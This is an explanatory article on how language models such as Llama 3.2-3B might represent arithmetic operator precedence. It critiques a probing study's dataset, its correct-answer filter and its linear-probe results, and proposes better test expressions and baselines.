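# How language models represent operator precedence, and how to test it

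## What it means for a language model to encode the order of operations

The expression 3 + 4 × 5 equals 23 under operator precedence, a convention that mathematicians and most programming languages follow. It ranks multiplication and division above addition and subtraction, so 4 × 5 comes first and gives 20, and adding 3 gives 23. Applying the operators from left to right gives 3 + 4 = 7 and then 7 × 5 = 35. Many simple pocket calculators return 35 because they perform each operation as the user enters it, and the programming language Smalltalk also evaluates arithmetic operators strictly from left to right. The answer 23 follows from a rule about notation rather than from the properties of numbers, and a reader has to know that rule because the expression doesn't state it.

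Large language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. They can often complete "3 + 4 * 5 =" with the right number, although nobody programs the order of operations into them. This raises the questions of whether they represent the rule internally and what would count as evidence that they do. In October 2025, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues investigated this in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (the Llama precedence study), using the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2-3B, a Meta model with about three billion parameters. They asked whether the model's internal vectors encode operator precedence, and whether the model computes an intermediate result, such as the 20 in 3 + 4 × 5, on the way to its answer.

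### Precedence, associativity and evaluation order

Arithmetic needs precedence rules because infix notation, which puts an operator between its two operands, can be ambiguous. Without these rules, 3 + 4 × 5 could mean either (3 + 4) × 5 or 3 + (4 × 5). Postfix notation doesn't need them because it puts the operator after its operands, so 3 4 5 × + can only mean "multiply 4 by 5, then add 3".

When operators have equal precedence, a second convention, associativity, determines how they group. The four basic operators group to the left, so 10 − 4 − 3 is 3, not 9, and 16 ÷ 4 ÷ 4 is 1, not 16. Brackets override both conventions, so (3 + 4) × 5 is 35.

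An expression tree records how the operations in an expression are grouped. The tree for 3 + 4 × 5 has + at the top, with 3 on one branch and × on the other, and 4 and 5 below the ×. The tree for (3 + 4) × 5 has × at the top and + below it. It contains no brackets because its shape already shows the grouping. An operation can be carried out only when everything beneath it has a value, so the lower operator goes first. Larger trees can allow more than one order (in (1 + 2) × (3 + 4), either addition can go first), but a tree with two operators allows only one, which makes short expressions convenient for a test.

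Precedence is a ranking of operators that is the same in every expression, with × above +. Evaluation order is the order in which the operations in a particular expression are carried out. In 3 + 4 × 5 the multiplication goes first, but in (3 + 4) × 5 it goes second, even though × still outranks +. In 10 − 4 + 3 the two operators rank equally, and the subtraction goes first because it is on the left. In 3 × 4 + 5 precedence and left-to-right reading give the same order, so a correct answer of 17 is no evidence that a model applied a ranking.

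An experimenter who labels each operator "first" or "second" is labelling evaluation order, and needs a further step to draw a conclusion about precedence from the results.

### How an expression passes through the model

A language model receives text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta, 2024). The tokeniser first splits the text by a set of rules, and no token can cross a split. *Peek2* (Zai and Klampanos, 2026) describes the rules that Llama 3 shares with several other models. Digits stay together in groups of up to three, so 23 and 35 can each be a single token. A space attaches to a punctuation mark that follows it, but not to a digit, so "3 + 4 * 5 =" splits into "3", " +", " ", "4", " *", " ", "5" and " =". The plus sign in "3+4" is therefore a different token from the one in "3 + 4" and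 has a different vector.

The model keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. In Llama 3.2-3B this vector has 3,072 numbers, according to the Hugging Face configuration file for a model built on the instruction-tuned version. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector looked up in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. It then passes through 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (a small feedforward network). Each block computes its output from a normalised copy of the stream and adds that output back to the stream.

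The MLP works on one position at a time. It can transform what the vector at "+" already contains, but it cannot bring in anything from the "4" next door. Only attention moves information between positions. At position $i$ an attention head computes a query vector $q_i$, and for each position $j$ that it can draw on, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. It then compares the query with the keys and takes a weighted average of the values:

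$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Llama 3.2-3B has 24 heads in each layer, and another matrix combines their outputs before the block adds the result to the stream.

The limit $j \le i$ in both sums is the causal mask, which restricts each position to information from its prefix, the tokens up to and including itself. Llama generates text one token at a time, each from the tokens before it. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. For "3 + 4 * 5 =", the relevant comparison is between the logits of "23" and "35".

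### What the vector at an operator token can hold

Consider the vector at "+" before any attention has taken place. The attention formula above treats its input as an unordered collection, so a transformer needs some extra signal about position, and where that signal enters makes a difference here. Many earlier designs add a position vector to each embedding, with the result that a "+" in second place and a "+" in fifth place differ from the start. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed an alternative, rotary position encoding, that leaves the embedding alone and rotates the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position. If $x_m$ and $x_n$ are the vectors at positions $m$ and $n$, the comparison between query and key becomes

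$$q_m \cdot k_n = x_m^{\top} W_q^{\top}\, R_{n-m}\, W_k\, x_n$$

where $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys, and $R_{n-m}$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two positions. *Translution* (2025), which writes out several position encodings step by step, gives the rotary version with the bare token embedding as its input. The values stay unrotated too, as *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) notes for Llama 3.1 8B.

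Llama 3 uses rotary position encoding, so before attention in layer 0, every identically tokenised "+" has the same vector, regardless of the prompt or its position in it. That vector can encode the token's identity and what the model has stored about plus signs in general, including their precedence. It cannot encode brackets, neighbouring numbers, or whether this addition goes first. If evaluation order can be decoded from this vector no better than by guessing from the operator's identity, that result reflects the architecture and would be the same for a model that had never seen arithmetic.

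After attention in layer 0, the vector is the embedding plus a weighted sum of values from the prefix. In this first layer, each value depends only on the token at its position, and distance affects only the attention weights. The stream at an operator can now contain diluted information about whether an opening bracket or another operator came earlier, and roughly how far back.

The vector at a token cannot depend on later tokens. Both 3 + 4 × 5 and 3 + 4 − 5 begin with "3 +", so the vector at "+" is the same in both (rounding aside), even though the addition is done second in 3 + 4 × 5 and first in 3 + 4 − 5. This holds at all 28 layers, because each layer computes the vector at a position only from the previous layer's vectors at that position and earlier ones, so no probe at "+" could tell the two cases apart.

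A set of four expressions shows how far this reaches. All use the same digits, with spaces around the operators:

| Expression | Value | Goes first | Prefix at + | Prefix at × |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 × 5 | 23 | × | 3 + | 3 + 4 × |
| (3 + 4) × 5 | 35 | + | (3 + | (3 + 4) × |
| 3 × 4 + 5 | 17 | × | 3 × 4 + | 3 × |
| 3 × (4 + 5) | 27 | + | 3 × (4 + | 3 × |

The set contains eight operator tokens. Before attention there are only two distinct vectors, one for + and one for ×, and each operator goes first twice and second twice, so the best possible accuracy at guessing "first" or "second" is four out of eight. After attention the prefixes matter, and seven of the eight tokens become predictable. The remaining error is unavoidable: 3 × 4 + 5 and 3 × (4 + 5) share the prefix "3 ×", and the multiplication goes first in one and second in the other. In general, if $v$ runs over the distinct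 vectors and $y$ over the labels, no classifier can on average exceed

$$\sum_v P(v)\, \max_y P(y \mid v)$$

and the causal mask puts an upper limit on how many distinct vectors there can be.

The tokeniser can provide one way around the mask. The splitting rules that Zai and Klampanos describe keep neighbouring punctuation marks together, so "2*(3+4)=" splits into "2", "*(", "3", "+", "4" and ")=". If the vocabulary has an entry for "*(", a single token holds both the multiplication sign and the bracket after it. The two expressions in the table that begin with "3 ×" would then differ at the × before any attention, and the eighth token would also become predictable. The same rules keep ")*" together in "(2+3)*4=". The Llama precedence study prints prompts both with and without spaces, so the tokeniser's output needs to be checked first to confirm that expressions are identically tokenised.

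The causal mask also limits what a negative result at the "+" can show. At the "=" sign, the model can attend to the whole expression and could work out there which operation goes first. It would then handle precedence correctly without encoding evaluation order at the "+".

### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that predicts some property from a model's internal vectors. For a yes-or-no property, such as "this operation goes first", the usual choice is logistic regression:

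$$p(y = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the model's vector at the chosen position and layer, $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $h$ (3,072 for Llama 3.2-3B), and $b$ is a constant. The experimenter freezes the model, runs it on many prompts, collects the vectors, and fits $w$ and $b$ to make the known labels as probable as possible. The experimenter then measures the probe's accuracy on prompts that were not used for fitting. Geometrically, fitting the probe means searching for a flat boundary between the "first" vectors and the "second" vectors. To predict a number, such as the intermediate result, the experimenter drops $\sigma$ and fits $w \cdot h + b$ to the number directly.

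"The vector at layer 0" is an ambiguous definition of $h$ because each layer produces several vectors. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) counts eight separate outputs in each layer and reports, from more than 144,000 probing runs on vision and language models, that accuracy depends on the combination of layer and output. The study averaged over all the tokens of an input, so its best locations may not be the best ones for a precedence test, which concentrates on one token, but the test must still specify which output it uses. For example, "after attention" could mean the attention block's output alone or the residual stream after the model adds that output to it. Only the residual stream still contains the operator's own embedding unchanged.

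If a probe succeeds on held-out prompts, the property is decodable. This is a weaker result than it sounds, because the probe does some of the computation itself. For example, a simple rule can score each of the eight operator tokens in the table. The score starts at −½, increases by 1 if the operator is ×, increases by 1 for each opening bracket in the prefix, and decreases by 3 for each closing bracket. The rule predicts "first" when the score is positive. It correctly predicts that the × in 3 + 4 × 5, which scores ½, comes first and that the × in (3 + 4) × 5, which scores −1½, comes second. It gets seven of the eight tokens right, which is the best any method can do.

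The score is a weighted sum, so a linear probe could compute something close to it from a vector that holds only the operator's identity and a record of earlier brackets, even if the model never combined the two. Real attention outputs are averages rather than counts, and a fitted probe would learn different weights, but high accuracy might still come from a rule that the probe learned during its own training.

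### Four claims and the tests they need

"The model encodes operator precedence" can therefore mean several things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

1. The ingredients of the rule are present. The vectors reflect which operator stands at a position and which brackets and operators came before it.
2. Evaluation order is decodable. A probe can predict from the vector at an operator whether that operation goes first.
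3. The model represents precedence as such. Its vectors for × and ÷ share a property that sets them apart from + and −, and the property stays put when brackets reverse the evaluation order.
4. The model uses that representation to produce its answer.

Correct answers alone can establish only the first of these. A model could complete "3 + 4 * 5 =" with 23 because that string was in its training data, or because it learned separate heuristics for small sums that happen to cover this case.

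The ingredients are almost certainly present. Operators with different embeddings differ from the start, and attention can bring in information about the brackets. An experimenter can confirm this with a separate probe for each ingredient, such as one that tests whether an opening bracket came earlier. These probes are more useful as a baseline, because only accuracy beyond what the ingredients yield on their own can support a stronger claim.

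To show that evaluation order is decodable, the experimenter trains a probe on "first" and "second" labels and tests it on unseen expressions. The experimenter should then compare the probe's accuracy with the accuracy that operator identity alone would give and with the highest accuracy possible from the prefixes. A result above that maximum would mean either that the operator token contained information about the rest of the expression, for example because the tokenizer fused "*(" into one token, or that the test set was small enough for the probe to exceed the maximum by chance.

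Training a probe to separate × and ÷ from + and − is not enough to show that a language model represents precedence. The four operator embeddings are points in a 3,072-dimensional space, and unless they lie in a common plane, a flat boundary can separate them into any two pairs, including × and − against + and ÷, a grouping that no convention recognises. A better test is to fit the boundary on × against + and then try it on ÷ against −, which were not in the training data. If the model stores rank as a shared property, the boundary should also separate the new pair. Before attention, this test has only two data points, and random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, so adding more operators and contexts after attention makes it much stronger. Bracketed expressions provide another check. If the probe tracks rank, its output for × should be the same in 3 + 4 × 5 and (3 + 4)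 × 5, but if it tracks evaluation order, the output should flip.

Even when a probe transfers between multiplication and division, the direction they share might reflect some similarity other than precedence, such as the fact that both operations scale a number. Probing can't distinguish these explanations because they predict the same labels, but they predict different effects on the model's answer when the direction is changed.

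Testing whether a model uses precedence information requires an intervention. The experimenter changes the part of the vector thought to hold precedence, leaves the rest alone, and compares the model's answer with a specific predicted number. If the change reverses the ranking of + and ×, the answer to 3 + 4 × 5 should move from 23 to 35. If it instead swaps the operators themselves, the model is computing 3 × 4 + 5 and should answer 17. Any other new answer suggests that the change merely damaged the computation. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues designed their intervention around the shift from 23 to 35. A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one because the "=" position may hold its own copy of the information. A change at the operator tokens could then leave the answer at 23 even in a model that relies on precedence.

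## Choosing arithmetic expressions that test precedence

An expression tests precedence only if ignoring precedence gives a different answer. Most short expressions don't meet this condition, including most in the Llama precedence study.

### The study's six templates

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues built each expression from three whole numbers between 1 and 9 and two operators. One operator is + or − and the other is × or ÷, so every expression mixes two precedence levels. They put each combination into six templates, which differ in where the brackets go and which operator comes first. They required the intermediate and final results to be positive whole numbers, which excludes 3 + 5 ÷ 2 and 3 − 4 × 5. This gave them 8,547 prompts.

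| Template | Example | Evaluation order | Answer | Answer from brackets, then left to right | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(a\ o_1\ b)\ o_2\ c$ | (3 + 4) × 5 | +, then × | 35 | 35 | 1,521 |
| $a\ o_1\ (b\ o_2\ c)$ | 3 + (4 × 5) | ×, then + | 23 | 23 | 1,197 |
| $(a\ o_2\ b)\ o_1\ c$ | (3 × 4) + 5 | ×, then + | 17 | 17 | 1,657 |
| $a\ o_2\ (b\ o_1\ c)$ | 3 × (4 + 5) | +, then × | 27 | 27 | 1,318 |
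| $a\ o_1\ b\ o_2\ c$ | 3 + 4 × 5 | ×, then + | 23 | **35** | 1,197 |
| $a\ o_2\ b\ o_1\ c$ | 3 × 4 + 5 | ×, then + | 17 | 17 | 1,657 |

The paper gives only the total, 8,547 prompts. The counts in the last column come from listing every combination that satisfies the rules, and they add up to that total if results of zero are allowed, as in 4 − 2 × 2. Allowing only positive numbers would leave 8,120 prompts, so the dataset probably contains some zeros.

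Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues then ran the model on every prompt and kept the 4,401 (51.5%) for which the correct answer had the highest logit. They used only these prompts to analyze the model's internals.

### How far a left-to-right reader gets

A reader who understands brackets but not precedence would work out whatever is inside the brackets first and otherwise go from left to right. This method gives the right answer on the four bracketed templates, because the brackets settle the order, and on 3 × 4 + 5, because the multiplication is already on the left. Only the sixth template, 3 + 4 × 5 and its variants with − and ÷, can distinguish this reader from one who knows the convention.

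Even the remaining template doesn't always distinguish them. Subtracting the correct answer from the left-to-right answer gives, for multiplication and division respectively,

$$(a \pm b)\,c - (a \pm bc) = a(c-1), \qquad \frac{a \pm b}{c} - \left(a \pm \frac{b}{c}\right) = \frac{a(1-c)}{c}$$

The terms in $b$ cancel. Since $a$ is at least 1, both differences are zero exactly when $c = 1$. For example, 3 + 4 × 1 is 7 in either order. Of the 1,197 prompts in this template, 252 have $c = 1$. The remaining 945, or 11.1% of the dataset, test precedence in the model's answers. Evaluating every prompt from left to right would give the correct answer on the other 7,602, for a score of 88.9%.

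The model scored 51.5%, well below what a reader who doesn't know the rule would score. It could have reached its 4,401 correct answers without getting any of the 945 right, so the total is almost no evidence about precedence. It did get some of them right, since the intervention experiment uses "2 + 3 * 3 =" (11, or 15 if worked from left to right) and "4 + 8 / 4 =" (6, or 3). But the paper doesn't break accuracy down by template, so we can't tell whether the 4,401 include a handful of the 945 or nearly all of them.

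The same collision can occur in other datasets. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) contains a benchmark of mixed expressions without brackets, and one of its printed items is 14 − 10/1. The answer is 4 whether the subtraction or the division is done first.

Division causes a further problem for any test that compares the logits of the two answers. The left-to-right answer to 3 + 4 ÷ 2 is 3.5, which is not a single token, so it has no single logit to compare with the logit of "5". Of the 945 useful prompts, 761 have a left-to-right answer that is a non-negative whole number. These are the natural starting set for testing a shift like the paper's, from 23 to 35.

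### What the filter on correct answers costs

It can be reasonable to keep only correct answers, because a model that can't do a sum may never compute the intermediate result that the experimenter is looking for. *All for One* (2025), which strips a model down to the parts it needs for mental arithmetic, also scores the reduced model only on prompts that the full model answers correctly. This makes sense when the goal is to explain how a model gets answers right, but errors are among the most useful data for testing whether it encodes precedence.

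Suppose the model answers 35 to 3 + 4 × 5. Its vectors at the operators might still encode that the multiplication comes first, in which case the error comes from how later layers use that information. Or they might encode that the addition comes first, which would link the encoding much more closely to the answer. Telling these cases apart requires comparing correct and incorrect runs, but the filter removes the incorrect ones.

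The filter also hides which wrong answers the model gave, and an accuracy of 51.5% could result from different kinds of error. It would be better to sort the answers to the 945 prompts into three groups: correct, left-to-right, and anything else. If most errors on 3 + 4 × 5 are 35, the model is ignoring precedence. If they are 22, 24 and 27, it probably has the order right and the arithmetic wrong.

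Some of the errors may not be arithmetic errors. Llama 3's tokeniser separates spaces from digits, so in ordinary text "3 + 4 * 5 =" is usually followed by a space token and then "23". If the space has the highest logit, the filter rejects the prompt, even though the model might well have answered correctly one token later. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues print some prompts that end at the equals sign and one that has a space after it, so the effect on their count is hard to judge. Anyone repeating the study can avoid the problem by ending spaced prompts with a space, or by scoring only number tokens.

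The filter also changes the mix of expressions. If the model answers some templates correctly more often than others, those templates make up a larger share of the prompts that pass. This also changes how well an operator's identity predicts its place in the evaluation order, which affects the shortcuts available to a probe.

### A better set of expressions

The first step is to increase the share of discriminating triples, values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ for which different readings give different answers, from a ninth of the test to a large part of it. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, dealt with a similar imbalance when they trained small transformers to compare two four-digit numbers. Numbers drawn at random rarely share their leading digits, so hard cases were scarce. They therefore sampled equally from five groups, defined by how many leading digits the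 two numbers were guaranteed to share. They also tested the models on contrast pairs, numbers that differ at only one position. These pairs revealed a temporary rise in errors on the thousands digit early in training, as the model began to learn when to answer "equal". The same approach suits precedence, because an average over six templates can hide a complete failure on one of them.

The expressions should also rule out alternatives other than left-to-right evaluation. A model might evaluate from right to left, rank addition above multiplication, or take the mnemonic PEMDAS (parentheses, exponents, multiplication, division, addition, subtraction) too literally and do every addition before any subtraction. Three short expressions are enough to distinguish all of these alternatives.

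| Reading | 3 + 4 × 5 | 3 × 4 + 5 | 10 − 4 + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator precedence | 23 | 17 | 9 |
| Left to right | 35 | 17 | 9 |
| Right to left | 23 | 27 | 3 |
| Addition before multiplication | 35 | 27 | 9 |
| Precedence, but addition before subtraction | 23 | 17 | 3 |

No two rows match, but in every column at least two readings give the same answer. Although 3 × 4 + 5 can't detect left-to-right evaluation, it is worth including because it detects right-to-left evaluation, which gives the correct answer on every test built on 3 + 4 × 5.

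The expression in the last column has operators of equal precedence. The Llama precedence study left out such expressions because it covered only mixed ranks. Reading $a - b + c$ as $a - (b + c)$ lowers the answer by $2c$, so the two readings never agree when the operands are positive. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026), a library of 101 documented student misconceptions written as executable procedures, includes this mistake. A student who makes it works out 29 − 28 + 12 as 29 − 40 = −11, when the answer is 13. The library also restricts the numbers in each problem so that the wrong procedure applies, the same precaution as excluding $c = 1$.

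In a study of internal vectors, expressions whose operators have equal precedence can also help distinguish a probe that has learned precedence rank from one that has learned evaluation order. Only the first should give both operators in 10 − 4 + 3 the same score.

Expressions that contain only addition can't test the order of operations, because every order gives the same result. A model that ignores the brackets in 10 + (4 + 3) still gets 17, but if it ignores them in 10 − (4 + 3), it gets 9 instead of 3. This may explain a result in a Utrecht University thesis, *On how transformers learn to understand and evaluate nested arithmetic expressions*, which reports that transformers could take shortcuts on expressions that nest to the left and had more trouble with expressions that nest to the right, particularly those with minus signs.

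Each bare expression should also come with two bracketed versions that use the same numbers. For 3 + 4 × 5, these are 3 + (4 × 5), which gives the correct answer, and (3 + 4) × 5, which gives the left-to-right answer. If the model gets both bracketed versions right but the bare expression wrong, it can evidently do either calculation, which suggests that the error is in precedence. The study's dataset already contains these bracketed versions, though the paper doesn't compare them.

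Expressions with two operators are convenient but limited, because only one operation remains after the model identifies the first. Longer expressions require it to apply the precedence rules repeatedly. The benchmark in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* has 100 expressions at each of 13 lengths, from one operator up to 30. One of them, 4 + 9 × 19 − 14 × 6 × 4 − 6, equals −167, but evaluating it from left to right gives 5,586. Long expressions also give a model more chances to make arithmetic errors, so the experimenter again has to separate these from precedence errors. Length and nesting also need to be tested separately. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) does this by testing ChatGPT-5 Instant on chains of 50 shallow terms joined by plus signs and on single expressions with brackets up to seven deep.

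Spacing is easy to vary, though also easy to forget. It changes the tokens and can hint at a grouping. The spacing in "3 + 4\*5" agrees with precedence, while that in "3+4 \* 5" contradicts it. A model that has learned the convention should answer 23 to both. If it answers 35 to the second, it is relying partly on spacing.

Finally, a prompt can redefine the convention, such as by stating that addition comes before multiplication. Then 3 + 4 × 5 equals 35 and 3 × 4 + 5 equals 27. This test is the hardest to pass from memory, since most texts containing "3 + 4 \* 5 =" continue with 23. It also lets the experimenter change the correct evaluation order without changing the expression. In a study of operator tokens, the new rule has to come before the expression, because the causal mask prevents the vectors at + and × from depending on later text.

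### Accuracy in a single forward pass

A model has to work out the evaluation order in a single pass through its layers only when it gives its answer as the next token, without writing out steps first. The Llama precedence study examines this case.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) tested five open models on two tasks and scored the first token of each answer. In the first task, the model had to compute a three-term expression with +, − and ×. In the second, it had to name the operation that comes first. For example, the correct continuation of "The first term to calculate in 6 + 2 \* 5 is" is "2 \* 5".

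| Model | Computes the expression | Names the first operation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.6% | 61.4% |

Four of the five models named the first operation almost perfectly, but they may have done so without using the precedence convention. Every expression in this task had exactly one multiplication and no brackets, so a model could score 100% by always starting its answer with the number just before the multiplication sign. Adding (6 + 2) × 5 to the set would expose that shortcut.

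The results for computing also need some care. Three operators allow nine ordered pairs, and a model that evaluates from left to right fails on only two of them, + followed by × and − followed by ×. Kisako and colleagues also excluded negative answers and answers of 200 or more, which removes many of the multiplications because operands can be as large as 50. They don't report accuracy for each pair of operators, so a model with 96.0% accuracy could still fail on some of the expressions that test precedence. Scoring only the first token adds to the uncertainty, because if a model's tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, an answer of 24 gets full credit when the correct answer is 23. Some cells in their results come from an easier comparison, in which the correct answer only had to beat one alternative, but they don't identify those cells.

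When the same expressions were written in words, as in "two times one plus three equals", accuracy fell from 96.0% to 85.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 82.2% to 45.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. The operations and their order hadn't changed, so a drop in accuracy on a new format doesn't by itself show that a model is failing to follow precedence.

### Written steps, tools and redefined rules

A model that writes out its working can solve 3 + 4 \* 5 by writing "4 \* 5 = 20" and then "3 + 20 = 23". Each line contains a single operation, so precedence doesn't matter within it. The model still has to choose which operation to write first, but anyone can check that choice by reading the steps.

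Tests of precedence need to mark the order of operations separately from the calculation. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), a Llama 3.3 70B model grades each written step of an arithmetic problem. Its instructions list the order of operations and numerical accuracy as separate criteria but call for a single verdict of correct or incorrect. For 3 + 4 \* 5, a first step of "3 + 4 = 7" or "4 \* 5 = 25" would count as incorrect, although only "3 + 4 = 7" is a precedence error.

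If a model passes "3 + 4 \* 5" to a calculator or a Python interpreter, the answer 23 is no evidence that the model applied precedence, because the tool's parser did. This differs from an agent that calls itself. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* describes an agent in which one component selects the next step and another carries it out. Both run on the same model weights, so the model still determines the order of operations.

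The clearest test of redefined precedence also uses written steps. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2025) told four models that + has priority over × and asked them to work step by step through nested expressions. They generated 200 expressions at each difficulty level. Accuracy without worked examples in the prompt was as follows:

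| Model | One level of brackets | Two levels, many operators | Three levels, few operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.5% | 13.3% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 94.7% | 46.5% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek chat | 70.5% | 14.8% | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 95.5% | 36.0% | 31.5% |

The two reasoning models followed the new rule on simple expressions about 95% of the time, so models can set aside the usual convention when asked. Examples helped the other models. Ten random examples raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on the easiest set from 63.5% to 90.5%. The cause of the collapse on harder expressions is less clear. Fioravanti and colleagues don't report scores for the same expressions under the ordinary convention, so the models may have reverted to multiplying first, or they may have handled the brackets incorrectly. Some of the expressions probably have the same value under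 both rules, which raises the scores a little. The models date from early 2025 or before and are a poor guide to current ones.

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to predict the outcome of short programs, with the ordinary rules as a control. They changed the meanings of operators but not their precedence, for example by making + subtract and − add. Accuracy reached 90% under the ordinary rules and fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when they altered the meanings and made the programs more complex. In another version, they replaced the operators with letters from a rare script, defined only in the prompt. A precedence test could also use unfamiliar symbols, since the model would have no learned precedence for them.

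How the prompt frames the new rule probably matters too. Chen and colleagues described a misconception to nine models and asked how a student who held it would answer. Across all 101 misconceptions, most of which have nothing to do with the order of operations, the models gave the predicted wrong answer 32.3% of the time, although they solved 65.7% of the problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 6.7% and 63.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning pushes models to correct a mistake rather than imitate it. A prompt that presents "addition first" as the rule of a new notation avoids that conflict, because 35 is then the correct answer.

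## Training a linear probe on operator tokens

Researchers were training classifiers on the internal vectors of arithmetic networks before transformers existed. In *Diagnostic Classifiers*, Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016) introduced the method for recurrent networks, which process an expression one symbol at a time and carry a single hidden vector forward. They wanted to know how a network that solves nested sums correctly computes the answers.

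### Diagnostic classifiers

The expressions consisted of whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus and minus signs, and enough brackets to determine every grouping, so precedence rules were not needed. Veldhoen and colleagues described two procedures the network might follow. In the recursive procedure, the network works out the innermost bracket first and keeps the unfinished outer results on a stack. In the incremental procedure, it keeps one running total and uses the earlier minus signs to decide whether to add or subtract each number as it arrives.

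Recursive and incremental evaluation of (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) both give −1, but their intermediate values differ. Just after reading the 3, a network that works recursively should hold 2 − 3 = −1, the value of the current bracket, while one that works incrementally should hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

Veldhoen and colleagues froze the network and trained linear probes to predict the incremental and recursive values from its hidden vectors. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the incremental values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. Hupkes and Zuidema (2018), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, report that another probe predicted whether the network should add or subtract the next number with 93% accuracy on nine-number expressions. Veldhoen and colleagues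 concluded that the network departs from the incremental procedure at some points, because their probes made relatively large errors on expressions with only one or two numbers.

The probes were linear so that they would read information out of the network rather than add computation of their own. Linearity doesn't guarantee this, but the design had two other safeguards. The rival procedures predicted different numbers for the same vectors, so an overly powerful probe would have fit both sets of numbers better. The hidden vector also had only 15 entries, so a probe had only 16 values to adjust. A linear probe on Llama 3.2-3B has 3,073, and the Llama precedence study tested no rival hypothesis.

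### The precedence probe and its single result

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues collected the vectors at the operator tokens in layer 0, before and after attention. They labelled each vector by whether its operation comes first or second. Using only prompts that the model answered correctly, they fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the vectors and tested it on the other 20%. It scored 100%, which they took as a strong indication that the model represents operator precedence.

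The experiment was meant to compare probe accuracy before and after attention, to see whether attention makes precedence easier to decode. However, the paper reports only one accuracy figure and doesn't specify whether it was measured before or after attention. It also omits the size of the test set and the accuracy of any simpler method.

The probe's accuracy before attention can be predicted without running the model. If every operator is its own token, its vector at that point contains only the operator's identity, so the best rule is to predict that × and ÷ go first. This rule is right for 66.7% of operator tokens when the six templates are equally common. A higher score after attention would show that attention had added information from the prefix, but that information could be as simple as whether there is a bracket.

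### What simple cues achieve

Each of the six templates has two operators, which makes twelve kinds of operator token. The table shows the best accuracy a classifier could reach using a few surface features of the prefix. The last column uses the template counts for the study's 8,547 prompts, before filtering for correct answers.

| What the classifier knows | Templates equally common | Study's mix |
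|---|---|---|
| Whether the operator is the left or the right one | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| Which operator it is | 66.7% | 66.8% |
| Whether it is inside an open bracket | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Which operator it is, and whether it is inside an open bracket | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| Both of these, and whether a bracket closed earlier | 91.7% | 92.3% |

When the templates are equally common, an operator's position doesn't help predict whether it is applied first or second, because the left operator goes first in three templates and second in the other three. Brackets are a much better predictor. A classifier that predicts "first" for operators inside brackets and "second" for all others gets all eight operators in the bracketed templates right. It predicts "second" for both operators in 3 + 4 × 5 and 3 × 4 + 5, so it gets one right in each and ten of the twelve operators right overall.

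A classifier can reach 100% accuracy on these templates without ever comparing the ranks of two operators. The bracket cue alone is enough on bracketed expressions, where precedence is irrelevant. On unbracketed expressions, operator identity alone is enough, because each expression contains exactly one × or ÷ and that operator always goes first. Adding expressions such as 10 − 4 + 3, in which both operators have the same rank, would remove this shortcut.

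### Why a probe on single operators can't reach 100%

No classifier that sees one operator vector at a time can get all twelve kinds of token right. Because of the causal mask, the × has the same vector in 3 × 4 + 5 and 3 × (4 + 5) but opposite labels, so the classifier must get one of them wrong. The other ten kinds of token have prefixes that determine their labels, so the maximum is

$$\frac{11}{12} \approx 91.7\%$$

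This calculation ignores the operands, but using them wouldn't improve the guess in the study's own mix. The unbracketed template is at least as common as the bracketed one for every first operand from 1 to 9, with both × and ÷, even though admitting only whole-number results could make some first operands more common with brackets. For example, 48 prompts begin with "6 ÷" and have no brackets, and 32 begin with "6 ÷ (". "First" is therefore always the best guess. The classifier gets the left operator wrong in all 1,318 prompts of the form 3 × (4 + 5) and the other 15,776 of the 17,094 operator tokens right, which gives the 92.3% in the table.

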